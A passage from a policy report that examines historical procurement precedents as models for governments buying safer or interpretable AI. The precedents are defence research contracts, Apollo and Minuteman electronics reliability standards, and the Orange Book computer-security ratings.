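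The extra commercial products are the clearest sign of spillover in this research. Beraja and colleagues contrast them with the limb makers' response, which tended to be to specialise in what the government wanted. The difference makes sense, because a firm can use the same trained algorithm for a police force and a chain of shops at little extra cost. Improvements to a language model could spread in the same way if the developer does not build a separate version for government.

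However, the kind of technology that spreads depends on what the government wanted to buy. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local unrest led Chinese authorities to buy more face recognition. They argue that autocracy and innovation can reinforce each other when the technology strengthens the ruler and the ruler's purchases stimulate further invention. These authorities used their buying power to get better surveillance, whereas advocates of safety requirements usually assume that a government will use it to ask for safer systems.

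### Research in the hope of a later order

American agencies often pay a company to research a new technology and, if the work goes well, buy the resulting product from it without inviting other bids. Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, call the implicit promise of this later purchase "guaranteed demand" and ask whether it leads companies to spend more of their own money on research.

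One of their examples is the competition to build a lunar lander. In April 2021 NASA awarded the contract for the next stage of development to SpaceX alone. Three months later its rival Blue Origin offered to contribute up to $2 billion of its own money to stay in the competition. NASA did not respond to the offer, but in May 2023 it awarded Blue Origin a contract worth up to $3.4 billion for a second lander.

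The fullest account of the theory is in a doctoral dissertation by one of the two economists, Cioaca (2025), in *The Role of Government Procurement in American Innovation*. In the model, two similar firms compete to build the better prototype. If their research efforts are e₁ and e₂, the first firm wins with probability e₁/(e₁ + e₂). With a prize of P and a cost of g for each unit of effort, its expected profit is

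P·e₁/(e₁ + e₂) − g·e₁

Each firm chooses its effort to maximise its own profit, taking the other's effort as given. Since the firms are alike, they both end up choosing

e = P/(4g)

Doubling the prize therefore doubles the effort. The prize can be a payment for the research alone, or it can also include the profit from making the product later. A firm that expects this profit will do the same research for a smaller payment and cover the difference itself. In the model, this arrangement helps the agency only if the winning firm can manufacture the product. Otherwise the agency does just as well by buying the research and the production separately.

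The agency in this model cannot see how hard each firm is working, but it can see which prototype is better once both exist. That assumption is reasonable for a lunar lander but much less so for interpretability, which is so hard to test that the agency would probably award a large final order based on other qualities it could observe.

To test the theory, Belenzon and Cioaca matched $4.2 trillion in federal contracts to publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2015. Agencies might favour companies that were already expanding, or ones that were in trouble, so simply comparing companies' research contracts with how much research they did could mislead. They therefore looked for changes in contracts that had little to do with the individual company. One method used changes in research contracting across the company's industry, excluding the company's own contracts. Another used the gap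 between the budget an agency requested and the budget Congress gave it.

Belenzon and Cioaca estimate that an extra $10 million in research contracts led a company to spend $5.3 million more of its own money on research and development. It also led to 3% more scientific publications and 12% more renowned scientists on the payroll, but had no effect on patents. The 2021 version of *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, which they revised in 2023, put the extra spending at $4.7 million.

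The $5.3 million figure is uncertain, with a 95% range of about $1.3 million to $9.4 million based on its standard error. A simpler comparison, without the industry and budget methods, gives about $0.4 million. Cioaca argues that agencies tend to direct research contracts towards areas that are doing badly, which would hide the true effect in the simpler comparison. That is plausible, but most of the estimated effect then depends on the method. The result for publications narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

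If the results are right, they are fairly encouraging for interpretability research. Much of that research is basic science, which Belenzon and Cioaca found does respond to public purchasing. But they found no effect on patents, which is a reason to doubt that the extra science quickly becomes technology customers can use.

The response was concentrated in large companies that could both do the research and make the product. These companies had good reason to expect further orders. Among firms that won a research contract, 81% later received at least one production contract without competition, compared with 35% of other firms. Investors also seem to value this prospect, as Cioaca estimates from share prices that a research contract was worth, on average, 19 times its potential revenue. But the gains went to a small group, as Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found in *The Private Value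 of Innovating for the Government* that only 7.5% of firms received even one contract in the top quarter by value.

Federal contracts made up only about 3% of sales on average, so a company may respond to government even when most of its revenue comes from elsewhere. But the share varied widely, and 77 companies got at least a quarter of their sales from government. A research contract also pays for some of the work in advance, which an ordinary safety requirement does not.

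Belenzon and Cioaca know the value and broad category of each contract, but they did not study what particular agencies required. They also cannot observe the promise of a later order, because officials do not write it into the research contract, so the two infer it from the kinds of companies and research that responded. Their results are evidence that expected demand can lead companies to do more science, but not that an agency can direct that science towards a particular safety property.

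They also found that the effect weakened over time. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 encouraged agencies to buy commercially available products, and agencies increasingly separated research contracts from production orders. An agency that subscribes to an existing language model is buying a commercial product that the developer has already built for everyone, and has little to offer as a reward for earlier research. To recreate guaranteed demand for safer AI, the agency would have to fund the research and credibly promise to buy the result.

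### Competitions that reward a convincing proposal

Companies also spend their own money to win the initial contract. Lichtenberg (1986), in *Private Investment in R&D to Signal Ability to Perform Government Contracts*, examined the "design and technical competitions" that the Department of Defense and NASA held when they did not know which company was most capable. The agency requested proposals, typically received them from three or four companies, and scored them. He estimated that about 30% of private industrial research and development in 1984 was related to federal procurement, and attributed almost half of the growth in private research since 1979 to rising federal demand.

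Lichtenberg published a later version in 1988. According to Cioaca's summary, it covers 169 contractors from 1979 to 1984 and finds that each extra dollar of competitively awarded contracts led to 54 cents of additional company research. Belenzon and Cioaca's figure is 53 cents, but the match is probably a coincidence, because Lichtenberg also counts contracts for ordinary goods and services, while they count only research contracts.

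"Company-funded" is also a slightly misleading label in both cases, because some of the money was public. Defence contractors can recover some of their independent research costs by adding them to the overheads on other government contracts. In 1983, major contractors reported $3.9 billion of such research, and the Department of Defense and NASA reimbursed about $1.6 billion of it.

Lichtenberg saw these competitions as a form of signalling. The agency can learn about a company's ability from a good proposal only if capable companies can produce one more cheaply than less capable ones. The company must also bear some of the cost, or a weak company would lose nothing by submitting an expensive proposal.

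Research is hard to separate from paperwork here because the competitions produced a great deal of both. Five proposals for one programme came to 240,000 pages. Lockheed reportedly spent about $75 million of its own money between 1964 and 1966 to improve its chances of winning contracts, and more than 1,000 of its employees worked on the proposal for the C-5A transport aircraft. Some of that work must have improved the designs, but it is impossible to tell how much from spending figures. Lichtenberg also saw little evidence that recent military research would probably benefit civilian technology, which makes the spillover from Chinese police contracts look less typical.

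An agency could hold a similar competition for interpretable AI, but it would have to choose carefully what to score. A written account of how a model works probably fails Lichtenberg's condition, and scoring it would mostly reward good writing. A developer with little understanding of its model can produce a persuasive account almost as easily as one that has spent years studying it, especially now that language models can draft the text.

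## Reliable electronics for the Minuteman missile and Apollo

Engineers in American missile and spacecraft programmes of the 1960s could run a batch of electronic parts for hundreds of hours and count the failures, which was a better way to judge suppliers than scoring their proposals. More reliable parts were clearly needed. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a history of the government's role in microelectronics, cites a 1952 study which found that vacuum-tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Two of the most demanding customers were the Air Force, for its Minuteman nuclear missile, and NASA, for the computer that guided Apollo astronauts to the Moon.

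Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite Apollo as a precedent for using procurement standards to govern AI. They credit NASA's strict requirements with making aerospace technology more reliable and with producing innovations, including in microelectronics, that civilians later used. The Apollo computer's records support the claim about reliability. The claim about civilian use needs qualifying, because civilian customers got much cheaper circuits, but these were less reliable than Apollo's.

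### Thousands of parts in series

Engineers of the period stated a part's failure rate as a percentage per thousand hours. At 0.1% per 1,000 hours, a thousand parts running for a thousand hours will produce about one failure. That sounds excellent, but a computer may contain thousands of parts and stop working if any one of them fails. Engineers call this a series system, and its reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its parts. If each of n identical parts fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that all of them survive for t hours is

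R = (e^(−λt))ⁿ = e^(−nλt)

The later version of the Apollo guidance computer, Block II, had 2,826 integrated circuits, each of which combined several components on one chip. The computer had to run for about 200 hours during a command module flight. The original plan was to leave it on standby for 90% of the mission, which would have cut this to about 20 hours. The table applies the formula to both cases.

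| Failure rate per 1,000 hours | One circuit survives 200 hours | All 2,826 survive 200 hours | All 2,826 survive 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.98% | 56.8% | 94.5% |
| 0.01% | 99.998% | 94.5% | 99.4% |
| 0.001% | 99.9998% | 99.4% | 99.94% |

The mission plan called for a 99.8% chance that the computer would work, and only the failure rate in the last row achieves that, even with the long standby. The MIT laboratory that designed the computer also concluded that it needed a failure rate close to 0.001%, as one of its engineers wrote in the project's final report (Hall (1972), in *MIT's Role in Project Apollo*). The laboratory considered adding backup circuits, but every arrangement used too much power, space or weight, so it had to get better parts.

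### Inspectors in the factories

Minuteman's engineers had the same problem over a much longer period. The missiles sat in underground silos and had to be ready to launch at the first sign of an attack. Components such as gyroscopes took hours to warm up, so much of the electronics had to run continuously, perhaps for years.

Autonetics, the division of North American Aviation responsible for the missile's guidance and flight control, wanted parts about 100 times as reliable as existing ones, according to a 1960 report reprinted in Electronic Design's *Firms Seek Ultrareliability For Minuteman Missile Program* (2000). If a missile had 5,000 parts, each with a failure rate of 0.01% per 1,000 hours, it would suffer about four failures a year. A hundredfold improvement would reduce that to one failure every 23 years.

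Autonetics proposed to station its own specialists in each component manufacturer's plant to watch how the parts were made. It also gave every component a serial number and kept a record of its manufacturing history, so that engineers could trace a bad part to its origins. This took "a massive amount of paperwork", according to Electronic Design, but the records covered actual parts and factory procedures, so they were more useful than a general promise of quality. The magazine reported significant achievements in 1960, but that was within about a year of the programme's launch, and the hundredfold figure was a goal rather than a measured result.

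The government had the market power to make such demands. In 1960 it bought 48% by value of the semiconductor devices that American firms shipped ($258 million of $542 million). Slomovic cites official data showing that the military also paid roughly twice as much per device, on average, as private customers did in the middle and late 1950s. Some of that difference must reflect more advanced products, but the higher prices gave suppliers a reason to accept the inspectors.

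### One circuit for the whole computer

In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype Apollo computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II. This was a considerable risk because the technology was so new. The MIT laboratory reduced the risk by building all the Apollo computer's logic from one simple circuit, the three-input NOR gate, which gives an "on" signal only when all three inputs are off. Designers can produce any logical operation by connecting enough of these gates.

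Hall (1965), in *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits*, explains why the laboratory chose the NOR gate as its standard integrated circuit. It was the only one available in large quantities at the time, and it was simple enough for several manufacturers to make interchangeable versions. Ordering one type in bulk kept the manufacturers competing and produced failure data quickly. The choice may have sacrificed some resistance to electrical noise. The laboratory also restricted other components, and its circuit designers complained constantly. The Block II computer needed a second version of the gate and a separate amplifier for the memory, but the two nearly identical gates still made up 99% of its integrated circuits.

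The 42 Block II flight computers contained about 119,000 integrated circuits. NASA's contractors must have bought many more, because they also built earlier computers and rejected some of the circuits delivered. Government customers as a whole took 94% of the country's integrated circuits by value in 1963 and 85% in 1964.

### Rejecting the whole batch

The laboratory made its testing procedure, the Flight Processing Specification, a contractual requirement. Circuits arrived in batches called lots, and every circuit went through electrical tests, physical stress and "burn-in", a period of operation meant to make weak parts fail early.

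Some defects showed up only occasionally under test, so removing the circuits that failed was not enough. A lot with several such failures probably contained others that the tests had missed. Engineers analysed the failed parts and sorted the failures by how dependably testing could catch each kind. In the main tests on a lot of 5,000 gates, they would tolerate 15 failures from weakly bonded wires, because spinning the parts in a centrifuge exposed that fault. They would reject the whole lot for two failures from corroded or scratched wiring on the chip, or for a single failure that nobody could explain.

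Only one supplier came close to the required failure rate, and the laboratory set these limits so that about 80% of that supplier's lots would pass. The other 20% had caused trouble in computers. Production managers pressed for looser rules, but using a rejected lot required a NASA waiver, which stayed in the computer's permanent records.

NASA already had a general quality standard that required contractors to document their processes and get approval before changing them. Hall considered it unenforceable on its own. The new specification enforced it indirectly, because a supplier whose process deteriorated was likely to have its lots rejected.

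The clearest evidence that the requirement changed suppliers' behaviour comes from a diode rather than an integrated circuit. Several lots failed because the voltage across the diodes was unstable. Engineers traced the fault to poor contacts inside the part, and the manufacturer informally added a test to catch it. A later order did not require the test, so the manufacturer dropped it, and lots failed again. The manufacturer then restored the test, and the buyers eventually wrote it into the purchase documents.

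Suppliers and contractors also did new engineering work. Manufacturers received analyses of their failed parts and corrected their designs and processes. Jack Poundstone worked on the computer at Raytheon, which manufactured it. He recalled in the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *AGC Conference 3* (2001) that the company had built up a laboratory to find the cause of every failure. This was mostly research into manufacturing rather than basic science, but it went beyond compliance.

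### How reliable the computers were

By June 1966, the circuits had run for 221 million part-hours. Their failure rate, calculated from figures in Hall (1966), was 0.003% per 1,000 hours. That was still three times the target, but much lower than the 0.01% to 0.1% that Hall later gave for standard commercial circuits.

By December 1971, when the final record ends, the 42 flight computers had spent a combined 876,000 hours or so in NASA's possession, including storage, and Hall counted five failures. All five occurred on the ground, and four were in logic gates. Dividing those four by the total hours for all the circuits gives a failure rate of about 0.0002% per 1,000 hours, well below the target. But the computers were switched on for only about 43,600 of those hours. If only those hours count, the rate is again about 0.003%, which misses the target.

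Hall argues that all the hours should count because the faults behind these failures, such as corrosion and slowly cracking bonds, developed whether or not the computer was on. That is plausible, though four failures are not much evidence. He also left out ten failures caused by loose particles inside the circuits. These failures appeared only when the factory shook returned computers much harder than a flight would. Including them would raise the lower estimate to about 0.0006%, which is still within the target.

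The result for the whole computer depends less on the method. MIT had calculated that the computer needed to average at least 3,000 hours between failures. It averaged about 8,700, even counting only the time it was switched on. Hall put the chance of a computer surviving a command-module mission at 99.6%, slightly below the original 99.8%.

Reliable parts could not prevent every problem. During the Apollo 11 landing, a radar in the wrong mode sent the computer so much data that it ran out of processing time. The software dropped low-priority tasks and kept the essential ones running. Hall thought that features like this, which let the computer detect trouble and restart, may have saved some missions. They made the computer more robust in a way that the failure rates of individual parts do not measure.

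### What commercial customers got

The government's share of the market fell quickly even though its purchases kept growing. These figures are Slomovic's, and those for 1962 and 1964 are partly estimates.

| Year | Total sales of integrated circuits | Government purchases | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% |
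| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% |

The exact speed of the decline is uncertain. For 1965, Slomovic gives a government share of 72%, while Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, gives 55%. By 1978 the share had fallen to 10%.

Falling costs drove much of the commercial growth. Mowery cites an estimate that production costs fell by 20% to 30% each time the total number of semiconductor devices produced doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would cut costs by 89% to 97%. Government customers bought most of the early, expensive circuits and so paid for much of the learning that made later ones cheap.

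Manufacturing knowledge also spread because the military wanted a second American company to be able to make an identical version of each circuit. The original supplier had to share its designs and enough of its production methods with a competitor to make this possible. Some military circuits went straight into civilian products, but more often companies used their experience of military production to design new commercial ones.

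Apollo's extreme reliability did not spread in the same way. In 1972, standard commercial circuits still failed at 10 to 100 times the rate that the Apollo computer's requirements had allowed. Hall wrote that any programme that needed better ones had to impose strict process control, test extensively and reject bad lots. Commercial customers did get some extra reliability from integrated circuits themselves, because each one replaced many separate components and the fragile connections between them. But most had no reason to pay for Apollo's testing, and military-specification parts remained a separate product.

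### Would it have happened anyway?

The invention of the integrated circuit is hard to attribute to the Defense Department, although Air Force Systems Command's *Integrated Circuits Come of Age* credits the department's policy with both the circuit's invention and its growth. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first working circuit in 1958 without government funding, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild worked out how to manufacture it. The armed services were paying for research into miniature electronics at the time, including $26 million for one Army programme, but they had backed other approaches.

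Texas Instruments, Kilby's employer, may still have invested in the hope of military orders, much as Belenzon and Cioaca found later contractors did. Mowery compares the prospect of those orders to a prize. Slomovic writes that the company apparently had only the military in mind, but Mowery says it recognised the commercial potential from the beginning. If Mowery is right, the company might well have developed the circuit without the military.

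The case that government influenced early production is stronger. IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors in 1960, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers, so production would probably have grown more slowly at first with commercial demand alone. Any estimate of the delay is a guess. Commercial sales grew from $6 million in 1964 to $197 million in 1968, but partly because government orders had already brought costs down. Computer makers also wanted smaller machines with fewer faulty connections, which suggests a delay of years rather than decades.

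The evidence that buyers' requirements caused the additional reliability is stronger still. Standard circuits had not reached Apollo's target even by 1972, and the diode manufacturer stopped its extra testing as soon as the buyer stopped requiring it. The limited spillover also makes it more likely that the requirement caused the improvement.

### The same buyer with less influence

Conditions in the 1960s were unusually favourable. The government was the dominant buyer and could measure the property it wanted, whereas it is far from certain that present tests can measure AI reliability. Suppliers could recover the cost of extra work through high prices, and the government's progress payments reduced their financial risk. Other customers also wanted smaller circuits with fewer failures, but they would not pay any price for them. In the investment inequality, the government share and the change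 in a seller's chance of winning were both large, and commercial sales added some gain.

By 1980 the first of these conditions no longer held. Commercial circuits had overtaken military ones in performance, and the Defense Department started a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years but spent nearly $900 million in ten. Mowery judges that the programme missed its objectives. Slomovic, writing before it ended, was more positive about the technology but found that only one weapon system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving the new chips.

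The comparison with Apollo is imperfect because this programme mainly paid for research and its managers restricted commercial use of the results to keep them from the Soviet Union. Those restrictions mattered more to manufacturers now that most of their customers were civilians. Several commercial chipmakers did not bid. Intel refused from the beginning to take part and developed the 80486, a commercial processor with more than a million transistors.

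## Security ratings for computers: the Orange Book, 1983 to 1999

By the 1980s the Defense Department had much less power over the computer market than it once had over integrated circuits, so it tried to influence commercial products by rating them. In August 1983 it published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, nicknamed the Orange Book after its cover. Government evaluators would grade each product for security, and agencies could ask for a particular grade when they bought computers. The department hoped that vendors would work towards higher grades. The top grade required evidence about how a system worked inside as well as tests of what it did, so the Orange Book is a useful precedent for anyone who wants governments to buy interpretable AI.

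### Secrets on a shared computer

Early computers ran one person's job at a time. In the 1960s, time-sharing let several people use the same machine at once from separate terminals. The armed forces wanted people with different security clearances to share a machine without seeing each other's secrets. Engineers call a computer that can do this multilevel secure.

In 1972 an advisory panel estimated that the lack of such computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. Teams hired to break into existing systems kept succeeding. Marvin Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that repaired systems were easier to penetrate the next time, because the patches generally introduced new flaws. He adds that vendors faced no overwhelming customer demand for anything better.

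The panel proposed putting all security functions in a "security kernel", a small core of the operating system that checks every attempt to reach data. The kernel had to resist tampering and be simple enough to analyse completely. The rest of the operating system could then contain mistakes without exposing secrets.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a government-funded research centre, wrote the kernel's rules as mathematics. Let L be the level of a person's clearance or a file's secrecy. A user or program s may read a file o only if

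L(s) ≥ L(o)

A program that is reading file a may write to file b only if

L(b) ≥ L(a)

The second rule defeats a Trojan horse, a program that does its advertised job while secretly copying, say, a top-secret file into an unclassified one. Bell and LaPadula also showed how to prove this kind of security by induction. If the computer starts in a state that obeys the rules, and every operation preserves them, it will always obey them, so nobody has to imagine every possible attack.

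Until the late 1970s the government mostly paid contractors to build such systems. Stephen Walker, the Pentagon official who changed the strategy, wanted companies to build security into their normal products and sell them to anyone (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). A government agency would then evaluate the products. That agency, later named the National Computer Security Center, opened in 1981 inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codes and electronic intelligence.

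### From D to A1

The Department of Defense (1985) intended the criteria as a yardstick for users, a guide for manufacturers on what to build, and a basis for security requirements in purchasing documents. Each class combined security features with assurance, the evidence that those features work.

| Class | Main features | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| D | Fails to meet any higher class | None sufficient |
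| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | Testing |
| C2 | Adds records of each user's actions and clears old data from reused storage | Testing and basic documents |
| B1 | Adds secrecy labels and rules that users cannot override | Adds an informal model of the security rules |
| B2 | Adds a more structured design, relatively resistant to penetration | Adds a formal model of the rules |
| B3 | Adds further protection, highly resistant to penetration | Adds a convincing argument that the specification fits the model |
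| A1 | Same as B3 | Adds a formal specification and a computer-assisted proof that it fits the model |

The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains the difference between features and assurance by comparing two painted picnic tables. They look the same and seat the same number of people, but the one made from treated timber will last longer. A buyer can easily see what a computer's security features do, but usually cannot judge how well the vendor built them.

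### What the proof covered

To earn an A1 rating, a vendor first stated the security rules as a mathematical model, usually Bell and LaPadula's. Its specialists then wrote a formal specification, which described exactly, in a logical language, what the kernel's operations do. They used a verification program approved by the Center to prove that the specification obeyed the model. They then checked by less formal methods that the code matched the specification.

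MacKenzie and Pottinger call this "design proof" because it applies to the specification rather than the running program. The drafters had planned a higher class, A2, that would require proof of the code itself, but they never added it because proving code was too slow. On one early project, trained specialists each verified two to six lines of code a day. At that rate, a kernel of 50,000 lines would take one specialist 33 to 100 years, and the field had fewer than 200 specialists.

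Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built a leading theorem-proving program, called design proof a "travesty of mathematical proof" because the code might not match the specification. Peter Neumann of SRI, a research institute, thought design proof was the sensible place to start. He argued that proofs about code are worthless if the specification is wrong, and that the main benefit of attempting a proof is that it exposes flaws.

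Both sides had some evidence from practice. On Autodin II, a military network of the late 1970s, the programmers worked faster than the specialists writing the specification, who ended up basing it on the finished code. On a later network project, Blacker, the same contractor had its specialists read the detailed designs and the code as well, and they found problems early.

Even a perfect proof covers only the rules in the model. Suppose a computer stops programs from changing a file while another program has it open. A top-secret program can then send a message to an uncleared one by opening and closing an unclassified file. The uncleared program keeps trying to change the file, and reads each refusal as a 1 and each success as a 0. This breaks neither of Bell and LaPadula's rules. Designers could slow such "covert channels" but could not practically remove them all. The Orange Book's guidance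 treated leaks of less than one bit per second as generally acceptable, but a channel running at one bit per second can leak a 128-bit encryption key in about two minutes.

John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory raised a more basic objection in 1985. He described "System Z", which responds to any request by moving every user and file to the lowest security level, so everybody can read everything. McLean claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem still held for this system. Whether this refutes their model is disputed, but it illustrates why it matters which property is proved.

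### How far this resembles interpretability

A1 evaluators wanted evidence from inside the system because nobody could test every situation it might encounter. Buyers of a frontier model have the same problem, and interpretability is meant to help with it. If engineers could see why a model approves a disability claim, they might be able to predict its behaviour on untested claims.

An A1 proof starts from a design that people wrote for a kernel they had tried to keep simple enough to analyse. A neural network acquires its behaviour in training, and no engineer specifies its internal workings, so anyone who ranks AI systems by interpretability, as some now propose, has no such design to check. There is also no formula for having understood a model, whereas Bell and LaPadula could state their rules in two lines of algebra.

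A proof establishes that a system will never do a particular thing, but it doesn't explain the rest of the system's behavior. Interpretability can explain a model's behavior without showing that the model is fit to buy, since an engineer might understand perfectly why it makes bad decisions. In one respect interpretability would be the stronger evidence, because it concerns the trained model that the customer will use, whereas the proof required for an A1 rating concerned a description of the program.

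The Orange Book's evaluators could not measure assurance directly, even for systems much easier to analyse than a neural network. They relied heavily on indirect signs, such as good documentation and careful development practices. The National Research Council pointed out that if two companies made identical products, the one with less documentation and no security-cleared staff would probably get a much lower rating. An interpretability requirement could easily end up rewarding the same indirect signs.

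### Few vendors climbed

The Center expected vendors to start at C2, which suited many existing products, and then move up to higher classes. Its staff called B1 "training wheels" for the stricter classes, where they thought the important work would happen. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Steven Lipner (2015) found from vendors' conference papers that many of them believed this too.

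In one of the first evaluations, IBM's access-control product RACF received only a C1 in 1984, although an official draft had named it as an example of C2. People at the time attributed this to its failure to keep data from deleted files out of new ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the computer too much, but a competing product had it and earned a C2 at about the same time.

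By 1990 evaluators had completed 12 evaluations at C2, and three products had reached B1. Only two general-purpose operating systems, Honeywell's Multics and SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. Multics had been designed with security in mind since the 1960s, and SCOMP had begun as a government-funded project, so neither was an ordinary commercial product that had moved up from C2. In *TCSEC*, which also covers the foreign and international schemes that followed, Smith (2013) found that very few products changed their assurance level between 1984 and 2006.

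The government responded in 1987 with a less demanding policy, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", which required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The number of evaluations completed rose from two or three a year between 1984 and 1989 to 17 in 1994, then fell to 11 in 1995 and three in 1998.

Lipner thinks the policy worked, and it probably did help. Most vendors put their standard operating systems through evaluation, so agencies could hardly avoid buying a rated one. But the timing of the evaluations does not closely match that of the policy. Evaluators completed only six in 1992 and five the next year, although a long queue could explain the delay. The totals also include repeat evaluations of the same product and some databases and network components.

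### SCOMP and the price of proof

Honeywell's Secure Communications Processor (SCOMP) was the first system to earn an A1 rating. Its kernel had about 10,000 lines of code, and the other software that users had to trust had about 10,000 more. The approved verification tools were slow and could not process the whole specification, so specialists did much of the analysis by hand.

Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version and never recovered its costs. When it planned a new version for better hardware, it asked its marketing staff how much larger the market would be with an A1 rating than with a B3. They estimated 5% at best. Honeywell decided to do no more formal work and to aim for B3.

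A1 and B3 systems have the same security features, so the 5% figure is close to a direct estimate of the demand for proof. It was only one company's forecast, but the company had already sold an A1 system and knew its customers. The staff were in effect estimating the left side of the investment inequality in the report's first section, and Honeywell concluded that it was smaller than C.

### The VAX security kernel

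Digital Equipment Corporation, one of the largest computer makers of the period, conceived its own A1 system in 1981, a security kernel for its popular VAX computers. The company finished a feasibility study in 1982 and had a research prototype running by 1984. The developers worked in a locked laboratory, with the main development machine in a second locked room inside it and no connection to the company's network. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements.

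Full field testing began in late 1989, and the system did well. Its developers were confident that it could earn an A1, although they had not finished the formal specification. But by then the VAX model it ran on was slower and more expensive than newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of connecting local computers, and potential users complained. Customers were also moving from shared computers to individual workstations, which made the original problem less pressing.

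Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager who made the decision, had reviewed the Orange Book's criteria before publication and later wrote a history that is one of the main sources on the book. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was a better business decision than selling an unprofitable product. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential customers.

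Lipner has an obvious reason to remember the market as hopeless, so his account needs support from other evidence. SCOMP's sales support it, as does IBM's decision in the 1980s to give away a B2 version of its Xenix operating system rather than keep marketing it. Neither shows how many copies of the VAX kernel Digital would have sold, especially if Digital had released it five years earlier with Ethernet.

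### Waived requirements

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in the market for high-security computers. A vendor needed years to build a demonstrably secure system and could need several more to have it evaluated. Blacker, for example, received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of detailed evaluation. By the time a system was rated, other companies were selling newer, cheaper and less secure products, and government buyers chose those. The secure product sold few copies, so the price of each had to cover a large share of the development cost. The higher price then put off more buyers.

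LOCK, an NSA-funded project that aimed beyond A1, shows how large that share could be. Smith, who worked on LOCK, reports that its secure core took 211,000 hours of labour, or about 105 working years. If a product that took this much work sold 30 copies, the price of each copy would have to cover about 7,000 hours of labour.

Buyers could choose the less secure product because officials did not enforce their own requirements. One person in the industry recalled requests for proposals that implied strong security requirements, "and then they would be waived, watered down". In the formula for Δp, the change in a seller's chance of winning, a 90% waiver rate removes nine-tenths of the advantage of complying, however good the test is. The Orange Book's tests were demanding. Government evaluators studied each product in detail, whereas later software security attestations rely on the supplier's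 word. But a rating helped a vendor only when an agency insisted on it.

Each waiver may have been reasonable by itself, because the computer with the better rating was often older and more expensive. Apollo's managers could also grant waivers, but they had no cheaper alternative.

Export controls reduced the market further. The State Department restricted foreign sales of B3 and A1 operating systems so severely that Digital expected to lose sales even to close NATO allies. The government restricted these sales because secure computers in the wrong hands could hamper American intelligence gathering. But it also wanted vendors to build these systems for a wide market, and the controls closed off much of that market. Export controls also covered the approved verification tools. Walker complained that the Center had made the tools' developers convert them to run on Multics just as everyone else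 was moving to stand-alone machines.

### Customers who wanted something else

The United States military had been the world's most important single buyer of computers since the 1940s. Lipner still concludes that the government market was too small to fundamentally change how vendors built their products. He gives no percentage for the government's share, but the vendors' decisions fit his conclusion. The vendors needed commercial customers, as Walker had intended.

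Those customers had little use for the higher classes. Banks worried more about people altering accounts than reading them, and they had no equivalent of secret and top-secret clearances. Each Orange Book rating required both a set of features and evidence that they worked, so a vendor could not earn a high rating for a simple product with excellent assurance. The criteria also largely left out protection against altering data, so vendors could not get credit for providing it.

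Even military users found the mandatory rules frustrating. In a Navy trial of secure electronic messages, a system built on Bell and LaPadula's rules proved almost unusable. An officer could not send an unclassified reply to a secret message, because the rules forbade writing to a lower level. Designers could add trusted exceptions, but each one gave more software the power to leak secrets. *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) includes a statement by Lipner that problems of usability and complexity were probably a major reason too few customers bought these systems. If he is right, faster evaluation and fewer waivers would not have attracted enough customers.

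### Documents for the evaluators

Vendors that aimed only for C2 or B1 had different complaints, including unclear wording. The criteria required control over access to "named objects", for example, but did not specify whether these included the channels that running programs use to exchange data. The drafters had years of shared experience and thought they knew what such phrases meant, but other people did the evaluations. The Center had also removed the examples of real products from the drafts, so vendors and evaluators could not use them to interpret the criteria.

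Evaluators and vendors argued about such questions in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In a 1988 entry, "security relevant" meant anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant to security. A former employee of one vendor told Lipner that evaluators "made up" interpretations when a product did not work as they expected. That is the vendor's side, and the evaluators were trying to apply vague language consistently to very different machines.

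The Orange Book asked for only modest design documents for C2 and B1 ratings. By the mid-1980s evaluators wanted much more, because they could not otherwise understand the products well enough to rate them. Vendors hired staff or contractors to write the documents, which went to the evaluators and did not guide the engineers building the product. This is perhaps the clearest example in the Orange Book's history of a requirement that produced paperwork. The evaluators' request was reasonable, but a description written after a design is finished is unlikely to improve the design.

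### Rated computers under attack

A rating applied only to the exact configuration evaluated, which was often not the one customers used. In 1991 the National Research Council reported that none of the computers the Center had rated had been evaluated with network software, although many would be connected to networks. Adding that software voided the evaluation. As late as 1996, Microsoft's Windows NT held its C2 rating only for stand-alone machines with their floppy disk drives disabled.

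In 1988 the Internet worm, a self-copying program, spread through computers across the network. Steven Bellovin, a security researcher, reread the Orange Book afterwards and concluded that nothing in it would have stopped the worm. A senior colleague disagreed because the B3 rating required a thorough search for bugs, but Bellovin did not believe the search would find them all. In his statement for Neumann's report, he adds that most of the recent security problems have been in applications, while the Orange Book concentrated on the operating system's core.

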